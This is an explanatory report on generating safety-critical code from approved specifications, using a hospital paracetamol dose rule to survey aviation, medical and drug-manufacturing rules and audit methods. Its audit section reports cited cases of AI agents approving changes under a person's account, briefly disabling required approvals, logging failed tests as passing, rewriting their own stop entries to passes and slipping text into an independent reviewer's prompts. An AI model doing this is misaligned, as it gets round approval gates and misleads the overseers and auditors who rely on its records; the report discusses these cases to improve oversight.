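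The pharmacist who writes the scenarios may also read "24 hours" as a calendar day. If so, every scenario will match the wrong specification. When a scenario and the specification conflict, the team should ask a third person or, if possible, whoever maintains the guideline, because either one could be wrong.

### Limits while the software is running

A hospital can also add a small, separate program that monitors each patient's doses and blocks any dangerous ones. Prokop lists a separate safety monitor among the common ways to reduce the effects of shared software errors. The monitor needs to check the software's output, not just whether the software is still running, because 85% of the incidents involved wrong output rather than a crash or a silent failure.

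If the monitor's developers take its limit from the approved specification, that limit will also reset at midnight. They should instead take the limit from the hazard analysis. A monitor that allows 4 g in any 24 hours would block the 03:00 dose. If the hospital sets the limit at 5 g to avoid too many false alarms, the monitor would allow the 03:00 dose but block the one at 07:00. The patient would still exceed the guideline's limit, but would get 5 g instead of 6 g.

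The monitor may also share a domain assumption with the main program. If both read the same dose record, neither will account for a tablet the patient took at home. A nurse could ask on admission about recent doses, or the monitor could compare the record with the number of tablets taken from the ward's cupboard.

A run-time limit can also cause harm. The A320's conditions for deploying its spoilers and reversers were a safety limit, and at Warsaw they delayed braking when the aircraft needed it. A monitor that wrongly blocks a dose could leave a patient without treatment. The hospital should let a doctor override the monitor and should record the reason, and somebody should test the monitor's rules.

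Of these approaches, only the monitor can stop an overdose that nobody predicted, and only if the dose is in the record. Hazard analysis and sealed scenarios are better at finding the error before a patient is involved. The three approaches work best together if different people prepare them, because otherwise one person's misreading could end up in all three.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal also relies on a specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that developers should support claims about the safety of powerful AI systems with quantitative guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification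 according to the world model.

The world model corresponds to D and the safety specification to R. If the world model is false or the safety specification leaves out a kind of harm, the verifier can produce a valid proof for a dangerous system. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem. They want the world model to account for its own uncertainty and describe several ways of producing each part, from weaker to stronger.

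In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can give strong guarantees about the real world. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the threats that worry people most involve systems such as the human body, which are too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions in impractical detail.

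The possibility that the specification is wrong is a serious objection to guarantees about an AI system that can act freely in the world. Better proof-writing doesn't answer this objection. AI models can now prove many programs correct at low cost, but that mainly improves the verifier. *The Specification Spectrum* describes formal verification as shifting "the burden of absolute precision onto the mathematical specification".

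The objection is weaker for a narrow program. A prescribing system can enforce a limit of 4 g in 24 hours without a complete model of the human body. The proof that it does so relies on far fewer assumptions, about records, clocks and staff, and the hospital can check most of them on the ward. Clinicians still have to judge whether 4 g is safe for a particular patient.

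## What aviation, medical and drug rules require of generated code

Aircraft makers were generating flight software from approved specifications long before language models could program, so aviation offers the closest precedent. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA developed with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and published in December 2011. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises it in a circular, *AC 20-115D*. Companies may show that their software is safe another way, but those that use the circular have to follow it in full. The European version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American one as far as practicable.

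### How DO-178C gets from requirements to code

DO-178C divides software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At the upper levels, developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. After each step, reviewers check that the result complies with the requirements it came from, and the team records which requirement each item came from.

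Some requirements can't be traced to the source text because a developer had to decide something it left open. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. "Four hours from the start of the previous dose" would be one, since the guideline specifies only "at least 4 hours apart". A specification-first pipeline could copy this rule by making the extraction model label every detail it adds. This would not catch the calendar-day error, though, because a model that misreads "24 hours" would treat its clause as a restatement of the source and leave it unlabeled.

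Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests reached. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the dose program contains this line, with the wrong daily limit:

```
allow if  gap >= 240  and  given_today + 1 <= 4
```

Three tests are enough.

| Minutes since the last dose | Grams given today | Answer |
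|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | Allow |
| 100 | 2 | Refuse |
| 300 | 4 | Refuse |

The second test differs from the first only in the gap, and the third differs from the first only in the total, so each condition changes the answer once. All three tests pass, but none uses a time near midnight, so even aviation's strictest coverage rule would not catch this kind of error in a specification. It is better at exposing code that nobody asked for. Tests based on the requirements would never reach a hidden rule for the user "admin", so the team would have to explain that line or delete it.

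### SCADE KCG and the checks it replaces

The DO-331 supplement covers development with design models, which are diagrams or other notations with exact rules. A design model replaces the low-level requirements, and software can generate code from it. The requirements that the design model implements must exist outside it so that reviewers can compare the two.

SCADE Suite is a tool of this kind. Engineers build a design model in it, and its code generator, KCG, turns the model into source code. Ansys, which sells SCADE, supplies the evidence a customer needs to qualify KCG at TQL-1, the most demanding of five tool qualification levels.

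According to AdaCore's *Code Generation Whitepaper*, a company using a generator qualified at that level doesn't have to review and test the source code separately, and can concentrate on the design model and the final application. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, which deals with European space standards, says users can skip verifying KCG's code only if they leave it unmodified. Both companies sell such tools, so they have a reason to stress the savings, but neither suggests that the checking goes away. Ansys describes reviewing the design model against the software requirements, much as reviewers would read code, and running the model in simulation.

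That is very close to a pharmacist approving a specification and everyone downstream relying on the code. But a SCADE design has one fixed meaning, while a prose specification may have several. The precedent supports a fixed translator working from a formal specification much more than it supports a language model working from English.

### What qualification demands

The committee behind DO-178C wanted to encourage automated tools, which may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. AdaCore explains that the committee required a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. The rules for showing this are in a separate document, DO-330, so that other industries can use them too.

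The level depends on what the tool does and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft's software would be.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

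A checker gets a less demanding level than a generator because it can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. Suppose a team proves that the dose program keeps the 4-hour gap. The checker belongs in the bottom row if the proof replaces only the tests for that gap, and in the middle row if the team also uses the proof to justify leaving out a run-time limit.

The vendor and the user of a code generator share the work of qualifying it. In AdaCore's *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016), the vendor writes "tool operational requirements", which define the code the tool should produce, and verifies that the tool produces it. The user then has to show that those requirements are good enough to justify skipping the checks the project wants to omit, and that the tool suits the project's setting. A vendor can therefore sell a tool that is ready for qualification,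 but each project has to complete the qualification.

Estimates for qualifying a tool at TQL-1 often run to hundreds of hours per thousand lines of the tool's own code. At 300 hours per thousand lines, a 50,000-line generator would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work.

Apart from the cost, a language model would have trouble with the operational requirements. The vendor of a conventional generator can list every construct in the input language and define the code for each one, but nobody can do this for English. The vendor could instead require that the code do what the specification says, but tests on a thousand specifications wouldn't show that the model meets this requirement on the next one. At TQL-1 the vendor must also trace the tool's own code back to its requirements, and a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no one can trace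 this way.

A team can freeze a model and its settings so that the same input always gives the same output, but this does not qualify the model, because it could still make the same mistake every time. Freezing the model also means giving up improved versions or repeating the qualification for each one.

### Verify everything, or qualify the checker

According to *DO-330 Introduction*, by the aviation consultancy AFuzion, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A language model used for such a process must therefore either be qualified or have its output verified.

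In the first, the team treats the model's code like the work of a new employee. People review it against the requirements, run tests based on those requirements and measure the coverage. If a model wrote the tests, people have to review those too. The model needs no qualification and the team can replace it at any time, but the team saves only the time it would have spent writing the code. The quality of the review also depends on the reviewers, as Garg's experiment showed.

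The second course is to leave the generator unqualified and qualify the checker. The team can then skip the tests and reviews that the checker replaces, and another supplement, DO-333, explains how formal proof can replace some testing. Djinnlang's design would suit this course, but the team would have to qualify its translator as well as the proof checker. The false proofs in the steel-rolling audit suggest this could take a lot of work. The team would still have to run tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the compiler or the hardware.

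For a program as short as the dose check, verifying everything by hand is probably less work than qualifying a checker. Qualifying one becomes worthwhile when a team has hundreds of such rules or regenerates the code every time a guideline changes.

### Medical devices and IEC 62304

Hospital software that enforces the dose rule may count as a medical device, depending on the country and on how much it leaves the clinician to decide. The international standard for developing such software is IEC 62304. The current text is the 2006 edition with a 2015 amendment, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, confirmed in July 2026.

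The standard requires manufacturers to trace each software requirement to a system requirement or other source, and to trace requirements to tests. They also have to verify that the requirements don't contradict each other, are unambiguous and are specific enough to test. A solver can do part of this verification once the requirements are written in formal logic.

IEC 62304 has no equivalent of aviation's tool levels. The manufacturer lists its tools, including any language model, in the development plan and controls their versions. The main work is verifying what the model produces. Evidence that the model rarely makes mistakes doesn't lower the software's safety class, because the manufacturer has to choose the class on the assumption that the software will fail.

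The Johner Institute argues that the standard's chapter on requirements is so muddled that some requirements documents satisfy the standard but are useless to developers. Even some large companies keep one version for auditors and another for developers. In that case, approval of the auditors' version proves nothing about the code. A specification-first pipeline can avoid this by giving the generator the same file that the pharmacist signed.

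The Johner Institute thinks publication of the second edition may slip to 2029. The committee received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and planned another. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that the working draft of July 2026 puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

### The FDA's guidance for device factories

Different rules apply to the software that a manufacturer uses to make its products. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (3 February 2026) covers software used in medical device production and quality systems, but not software in the device itself. It explicitly includes AI tools used for these purposes. Its recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate production software.

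The manufacturer first identifies the purpose of each software function. It then decides whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety and matches the amount of testing to the risk. In one example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, the FDA doesn't consider the function high-risk, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high.

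This reasoning works for a mislabeled box but is less convincing for a specification, because reviewers miss so many errors. A manufacturer that cites expert approval to lower the risk rating of an extraction step should know how many errors the expert catches.

Tools that test production software also need validation, though usually less of it. The FDA's example is a function that records a user's actions and turns them into test scripts. It is low-risk because it runs in a separate test environment and a failure would only cause delays. A checker that lets generated code onto the production line with no further review wouldn't fit that description.

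The guidance also accepts unscripted testing, in which testers rely on their experience of past failures rather than written instructions. This helps when the specification is wrong, because an experienced tester may try a dose just after midnight even though no clause mentions midnight.

### European rules for making medicines

*Annex 11* (2011) of the European Commission's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers software used in drug manufacturing in the EU. It doesn't apply to a hospital's dose rule, but a factory has the same problem when it turns a written manufacturing procedure into control software. The annex requires user requirements to be based on a documented risk assessment and to be traceable throughout the life of the system. The factory must also document that its automated testing tools are adequate, which is a less demanding form of qualifying the checker.

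The July 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11*, from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, goes further. It would require the company that uses the software to approve the requirements itself. If a vendor wrote them, the company would have to review them carefully, make any changes and take ownership of the result. A company could presumably treat a specification from a language model the same way.

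Under the draft, however, a test doesn't count towards validation if nobody can trace it to a requirement or specification. This is awkward when an expert who knows the source procedure writes a test that contradicts the approved specification. That test may be the most valuable one anyone runs, but the draft doesn't clearly allow for it. The company can solve this by listing the source document's sentences as top-level requirements, so that the expert's test can be traced to them.

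PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a new annex on AI that is also in draft, would bar language models from critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, a qualified person would have to make sure that the output is suitable. The draft covers models that learned their function from data "rather than being explicitly programmed", and it doesn't mention code written by AI. A finished program with fixed rules seems to fall outside it, even if an AI wrote the rules. The ban would cover a language model that reads operators' notes during production and whose output is used in deciding whether to release a batch.

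The ban's future is uncertain. The consultation suggested support for allowing language models, and the European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July on safeguards that might make this possible. One of the agency's questions for the experts was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

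The draft also says that if a company tests a model less because a person checks its output, it has to monitor that person's performance like any other manual process. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production problems. Its quality team approved every rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that makes sterile products, and at a packaging site it rated everything medium or low because it didn't find words such as "sterile". Each rating looked reasonable, and the fault appeared only when someone compared several months of results by site. A pharmacist who approves clauses one at a time could overlook a similar pattern, such as a model that drops "urgent" from every recommendation.

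The drafts of Annex 11 and Annex 22 were due to be final by the end of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November. The revision of Annex 11 may take longer, since GMP Publishing reported in 2026 that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until the revision is finished.

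### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The dose program only adds up doses and compares the total with a limit, which involves no such inference, so it isn't an AI system even though a language model wrote it.

This boundary is not always clear. The Act's preamble excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a lawyer could argue that this doesn't cover rules written by a language model. That argument looks weak because the definition depends on what the system does when it runs, and it looks weaker still if a pharmacist corrected and signed the specification. The preamble also counts some systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, so a program that works through hundreds of clinical rules to suggest a diagnosis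 might be an AI system even if people wrote every line.

If a language model reads the patient's record while the software runs, the product contains an AI system, and the duties for high-risk systems may apply. The EU has postponed those duties. IntuitionLabs gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

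### Who has to approve the specification

The specification matters to some extent under all of these rules, but they differ on who must approve it and how independent the approver must be of its author.

| Rules | Who is responsible | What they compare it with | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, levels A and B | The applicant's reviewers | The system requirements | Somebody other than the author must check it |
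| IEC 62304 | The manufacturer | System requirements and measures to control risk | Left to the manufacturer |
| Annex 11, 2025 draft | The company that uses the software | GMP requirements and the company's own processes | The company must approve it even if a vendor wrote it |
| Annex 22, 2025 draft (for the description of an AI model's intended use) | An expert in the process | Detailed knowledge of the process and its data | Applies to testing: staff who have seen the test data stay out of training, or work alongside someone who hasn't |

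DO-178C has the clearest rule on independence, but it was written with human authors in mind. An engineer who prompts a language model, corrects its draft and then signs it could claim to be independent of the author. That would defeat the rule's purpose, because the engineer has helped to choose the wording and has a stake in it. The safer reading treats whoever ran the extraction as the author and requires a second person to check the result against the source.

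How the team files its documents determines what that person checks the specification against. If the guideline is filed as a controlled document at the top of the chain, each clause of the specification must be linked to the guideline and compared with it. But a team can also file the model's specification as its user requirements, which puts the specification at the top. All the tests and code may then be traced to its clauses, but nothing in the file would require anyone to open the guideline.

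## How to audit a system built this way

An auditor usually arrives long after the model's sessions have ended. They must judge whether the dose program follows the guideline using only the records the team saved and the tests that can still be run.

### What the team needs to keep

| Item | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Guideline: edition and a saved copy | Which text the specification should match |
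| Specification: signed version and earlier drafts | What the pharmacist accepted, and what changed before the signature |
| Extraction: model version, settings and full prompt | What instructions the model had, and whether somebody can repeat the extraction |
| Open questions and their answers | Who decided, for example, that the 4 hours run from the start of a dose, and why |
| Review: reviewer, objections and approval | Who compared the specification with the guideline, and whether anyone dealt with the objections |
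| Generator: model version and everything it received | Whether the code could have come from anything besides the signed specification |
| Checks: tool version, test cases, results and times | What the team tested, and on which version of the code |
| Hashes of all these files | Whether the items belong together |

The approval should contain the hashes of the guideline and the specification. The generator's entry and each check result should contain the hashes of the specification and the code. The auditor can then recalculate the hashes and follow them from the guideline to the program running in the hospital. If someone changed "4 g" to "5 g" in the specification after the pharmacist signed, its hash won't match the one in the approval. However, matching hashes don't show that the specification is right.

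The team has to save all this as it works, because intent that developers state only in a chat disappears with the session, as *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out. The coding tool Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, according to *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of twelve weeks of AI-written code at a London fintech startup.

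### Who approved it, and who kept the record

The startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. It required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main version of the product. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes that the study counted met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using the GitHub account of Manji, the technical lead. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by a person.

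Manji made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but didn't record which. Someone may have looked at the changes behind the 71 approvals, but no auditor can now find out. A pharmacist's signature would have the same weakness if an agent could use the pharmacist's login.

Manji also recalculated whether each approval applied to the exact version that went into the product, and whether that version had passed the required tests beforehand. All 263 changes passed. Some changes from the preceding days failed, and the session transcripts show why. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, let one change through and restored the setting ten seconds later. Another script logged four changes as passing their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before it went in. An auditor can recalculate approvals of a specification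 the same way instead of relying on the team's log.

Conditional approvals are also a risk, because the condition can be lost. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. If a pharmacist writes "approved, once someone confirms the rule for infusions", the pipeline should treat that as a refusal.

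An agent that records its own work may also alter the record. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, an agent compared the project's files after each block of tasks and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in four. In another case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived. The researchers also found undeclared changes in checks that the agent had recorded as clean. Many of the undeclared changes had harmless causes, such as file-synchronisation software, but the agent was still deciding what the auditor would see. Conventional software should write the record, in storage the agents can't edit.

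### An audit in six steps

Once the hashes match and the approvals are genuine, the auditor can test the system itself.

| Step | Failure it can find |
|---|---|
| 1. Trace sampled clauses back to the guideline and forward to the code and tests | Invented or misread clauses, and clauses that nobody implemented or tested |
| 2. Search the guideline for rules with no clause | Omissions |
| 3. Repeat the extraction with another model | Random slips, and ambiguities that nobody flagged |
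| 4. Plant errors in a copy of the specification | Reviewers who miss too much |
| 5. Confirm what the generator could see | Code based on text that nobody approved |
| 6. Regenerate the code and compare its behaviour | Gaps in the specification, and behaviour it doesn't mention |

An auditor could catch the calendar-day error in step 1 by comparing the two phrases carefully, or in step 3 if the second model interprets "24 hours" differently. Step 6 would not reveal it, because any program that follows the specification resets its count at midnight.

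A small random sample in step 1 can easily miss mistakes in the specification. Suppose 3 of the 200 clauses are still wrong after review. A random sample of 30 clauses has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor still has to recognise the mistake. It is better to trace every clause that contains a limit, a time or an exception, and to sample the rest.

To trace a clause forward, the auditor finds the code that enforces it and removes that code from a copy of the program. If every test still passes, no test checks the clause.

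Step 2 works best if a clinician who hasn't seen the specification lists the rules in a few pages of the guideline, including any in footnotes and appendices. If even one of those rules has no matching clause in the specification, the team should search the whole guideline for other missing rules.

In step 3, the auditor checks each difference between the two extractions against the team's list of open questions. Suppose only the second model measures the 4 hours from the end of the previous dose. If the list includes the question of when the 4 hours start, along with the pharmacist's answer, the team has dealt with it. If the question isn't there, the first model probably chose one reading without reporting the ambiguity.

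For step 4, the auditor should choose the planted errors, and the reviewers shouldn't know which review is the test. The altered copy must never reach the generator.

Step 5 requires the full text that the generator received, because a description of the procedure may not match what happened. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* used a separate reviewing agent, which was supposed to receive only a file's location and the stage of the work. In 39 of the 81 surviving prompts, the main agent had added its own text, such as claims that earlier problems had been fixed. An auditor who read only the workflow's instructions would have believed that every review was independent.

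### AuditCoder's links from plan to code

Forward tracing is slow when one clause affects code in several places. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) describes a system that records the links between clauses and code while it writes the program.

The system first divides the task into parts. Before any code exists, it gives each part an ID, a goal and a contract, which states what the part receives and what it must return. It then assigns each function, and the code that joins the functions, to exactly one part. Test results and later repairs carry the same IDs. When a test fails, the system applies fixed rules to this record to choose which parts the model may edit, and leaves the rest of the code alone. If the evidence doesn't point clearly to any part, the system makes no repair.

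Huang and colleagues tested the record by planting one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder selected an area to repair in 93 programs and selected no area in the other seven. The researchers inspected the 93 areas by hand and found that 88 included the part with the planted fault. An auditor who knew that the dose program was giving wrong answers could use links like these to find the responsible code.

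The links did not lead to more repairs. AuditCoder fixed 85 of the 100 faults, while two systems without such a record fixed 86 and 87. Repairs can also change more of the program than the size of the chosen area suggests. In a separate set of naturally occurring failures, the areas covered 22% of the parts on average, but the successful repairs changed about 56% of the program's lines.

In an audit of 200 other programs, an average of 97.25% of the records for the smallest parts had every required field filled in. Huang and colleagues call this "field completeness, not semantic correctness". They didn't measure whether the records help people review code. All the planted faults were in the code, so the study doesn't show what happens when the plan is wrong.

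### Regenerating the code: AfterVibe

In step 6, a model that has never seen the existing program writes a new one from the signed specification, and the auditor runs both on the same dosing histories. Suppose the specification doesn't mention half doses, and the old program refuses them but the new one allows them. The difference shows that the old program's behaviour came from somewhere other than the specification, and a pharmacist has to decide whether half doses should be allowed.

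*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tested a similar method at Meta, but reversed the order of a specification-first pipeline by writing the specification after the code. For each of 72 finished code changes that developers had asked an AI to make, a model wrote a specification from the conversation and the code. A second agent then tried to rebuild the change from only that specification and the project as it was before the change.

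Each rebuilt version received a score out of 6. Up to 3 points came from tests the developer had run in the original session, and up to 2 came from a list of required behaviours that a model had compiled without using the specification. The last point depended on a model's overall comparison of the two versions.

The average score was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the agent worked from the developer's description of the change. Just over half (54.4%) of the rebuilt versions passed all three parts in full. In one example, the developer's description didn't distinguish a failure to read a record from a failure to delete it, and the rebuilt code counted the two together. The model's specification stated the difference, and the code built from it handled the two correctly.

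When a score was below 6, a model rewrote the specification to fix the problem and the agent tried again, up to three times. This raised the average to 5.74. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best attempt for each task, so retries could not lower it.

Auditors should be cautious about this step, because agreement between two new versions of the dose program is little evidence that the specification is complete. Paltenghi and Chandra rebuilt each change three times and compared the results in pairs. Pairs that both succeeded had an average similarity of 0.888, where 1 means identical text, and pairs that both failed averaged 0.856. They conclude that a weak specification can lead separate agents to the same wrong solution, although the same model wrote all the versions, which may have made them more alike.

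The tests were also poor at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. For 58% of the tasks, they passed on the code from before the developer's change, and for 51% they passed on code written for a different task. Many only confirmed that the project could still be built and run. The list of required behaviours did far better, passing on none of the old code and on 1.4% of the unrelated code. The auditor's comparison, like any other checker, needs to be tested on programs with known faults.

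Paltenghi and Chandra treated the original code as correct, so a high score means that the specification describes that code well enough to rebuild it. An auditor can't assume that the original code is correct.

### Thirty days, ninety days and drift

An audit applies to particular versions of the files, and any later change can make its findings outdated. Drift occurs when the source, specification, tests and code diverge as any of them changes.

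*Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) gives the example of a shopping-cart policy built with IBM's coding tool Bob. A period in the design changed from 30 to 90 days, but the code still used 30. Nobody had updated the tests to expect 90, so they all passed. Every requirement ID also still connected to the right items.

The same thing could happen if a new edition of the guideline lowered the dose rule's limit from 4 g to 3 g. Someone updates the clause, which keeps its number, 3, and its links to the same code and tests. One test confirms that the program allows a fourth gram, and another that it refuses a fifth. Both pass because the program still enforces the old limit. An auditor who checks only the links and test results would find nothing wrong, even though patients can receive a gram too much.

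Links should therefore record the wording of the clause as well as its number. Each link can store a hash of the clause as it stood when somebody last compared it with the linked code or test. When the wording changes, the hash no longer matches, and the software marks the approval, the code, the tests and any proof as out of date until somebody has dealt with each one. Harmless rewording will also trigger this, which is inconvenient but safe.

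Before anyone changes the code, a tester should also write a test for the new rule and confirm that the old program fails it. Here, the test would require the program to refuse a fourth gram. If the old program passed, the test could not show whether the change had been made.

How much work the team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| What changed | What the team has to do again |
|---|---|
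| The guideline | Compare the editions, revise the affected clauses, and repeat everything in the next row |
| The specification | Approval, code generation, tests and proofs |
| The generator's model or settings | Code generation and all checks of the code |
| The code, edited by hand | All checks of the code, and a revised specification if the behaviour has changed |
| A test or the checker | The changed check, on the current program and on programs with known faults |

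After an emergency repair to the code, somebody also has to correct the specification, or the next regeneration will undo the repair.

Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, would avoid much of this work by keeping fewer documents, arguing that permanent prose specifications become a second system beside the code and soon fall behind it. Eisele recommends writing a short brief for each change, discarding most of it after release, and keeping the lasting facts in tests, database rules and access policies, where a violation causes a failure.

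This is good advice for planning notes, which an agent might mistake for current requirements. A hospital still has to keep the signed specification, but it can make that short and move old plans to an archive that the agents can't open. For changes involving regulated data, Eisele also wants stronger separation, so that the agent writing the code isn't the only source of the requirements and tests.

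### Three early cases

Published accounts from regulated industries are still few, and none of these three includes an outside audit.

In *A specification-driven approach to improve the reliability of AI-generated SDTM transformation programs*, Markov (2026) used eight functions that convert clinical trial data into SDTM, a standard format. Markov works at Amazon Web Services and did the study with a programming team at the drug company Merck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each function from each of three prompts: a prose description, a specification with example inputs and outputs, and that specification plus the project's coding rules and test script.

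*Specification Is All You Need*, by Ujwal, Tomlin and colleagues, reports on a student project at Purdue University with support from Johnson & Johnson. The students wrote a specification for cleaning data from cancer trials, and language models turned it into programs.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. One experienced engineer, working with four AI agents, built a digital signature service that the bank had planned for a team of four.

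| Case | Measured | Claimed without a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | Correctness of 20%, 84% and 90% with the three prompts; fit with the existing code of 0%, 0% and 70% | The method is safe and compliant, and the specification matters more than the model |
| Ujwal and colleagues | No mismatches with the reference output in six tables, with over 10 million cells | Automatic checks reduced the time people spent on review |
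| Vilas Boas and colleagues | Five features in three sprints (work periods) instead of six; all 113 integration tests passed; 90% of AI-written code accepted at first review | Quality matched that of a four-person team |

Markov's jump from 20% to 84% is partly due to the scoring. The checks came from the specification, which the model didn't see with the first prompt, and one check required error messages to match the specification word for word. But some of the gain is real, because the model often wrote the wrong program when given only the prose. For a function that only had to find a patient's latest recorded date, it wrote 917 lines, with extra rules nobody requested. Markov tested one model, so the study can't show whether the specification or the model matters more.

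In one failure that would interest an auditor, a function depended on a reference file whose layout none of the prompts described, and the model invented a wrong layout all three times.

The students' perfect match with the reference output is impressive as a test of conformance, but they had been working towards it by using mismatches on the same data to revise the specification. The match doesn't show that the reference output was right or that the programs would work on another trial's data.

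At Itaú, the test pass rate had to be 100%, because the bank's software blocked any release with a failing test. The agents wrote both the code and the tests from the same specifications, and the engineer then reviewed the tests and added to them. The one defect found after validation was an accessibility problem, and no defects appeared after release. Vilas Boas and colleagues acknowledge that no external reviewer audited the figures. At least one figure is wrong, because they report a 51% reduction in effort per unit of work, but a fall from 8.93 hours to 2.2 would be 75%.

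The engineer's experience with the bank's systems was the main quality check on the agents' work. That may be efficient, but it leaves an auditor almost no independent judgment to examine. Vilas Boas and colleagues suggest that two engineers and a part-time product specialist would be a more durable arrangement.

### Can a complete record mislead?

A sceptic could object that this record-keeping makes a system look safe without making it safe. The calendar-day version of the dose program could have every item in the auditor's table: a saved guideline, a genuine signature, an isolated generator, a valid proof and matching hashes. A thick file might even do harm if the auditor skips the tests because of it.

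The objection is right that the record by itself may not reveal a problem. Manji's 71 approvals looked like any others, and Eisele's links were all intact. But without a record, the auditor couldn't have found the problem in either case, and nobody could repeat the extraction or confirm what the generator saw. The record is worth keeping mainly because it lets someone else redo the work and possibly get a different answer.

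An auditor can reduce the risk of false reassurance by running a clinician's sealed scenarios before reading the team's file, so that they see any failures before they see the proof.

The auditor should also report the state of the record separately from the test results. For example, the auditor might report that all 200 clauses had a source, that reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, and that the program wrongly allowed a dose in 1 of 30 scenarios. A hospital that read only "fully traceable" would not learn about the six errors the reviewers missed or the wrongly allowed dose.
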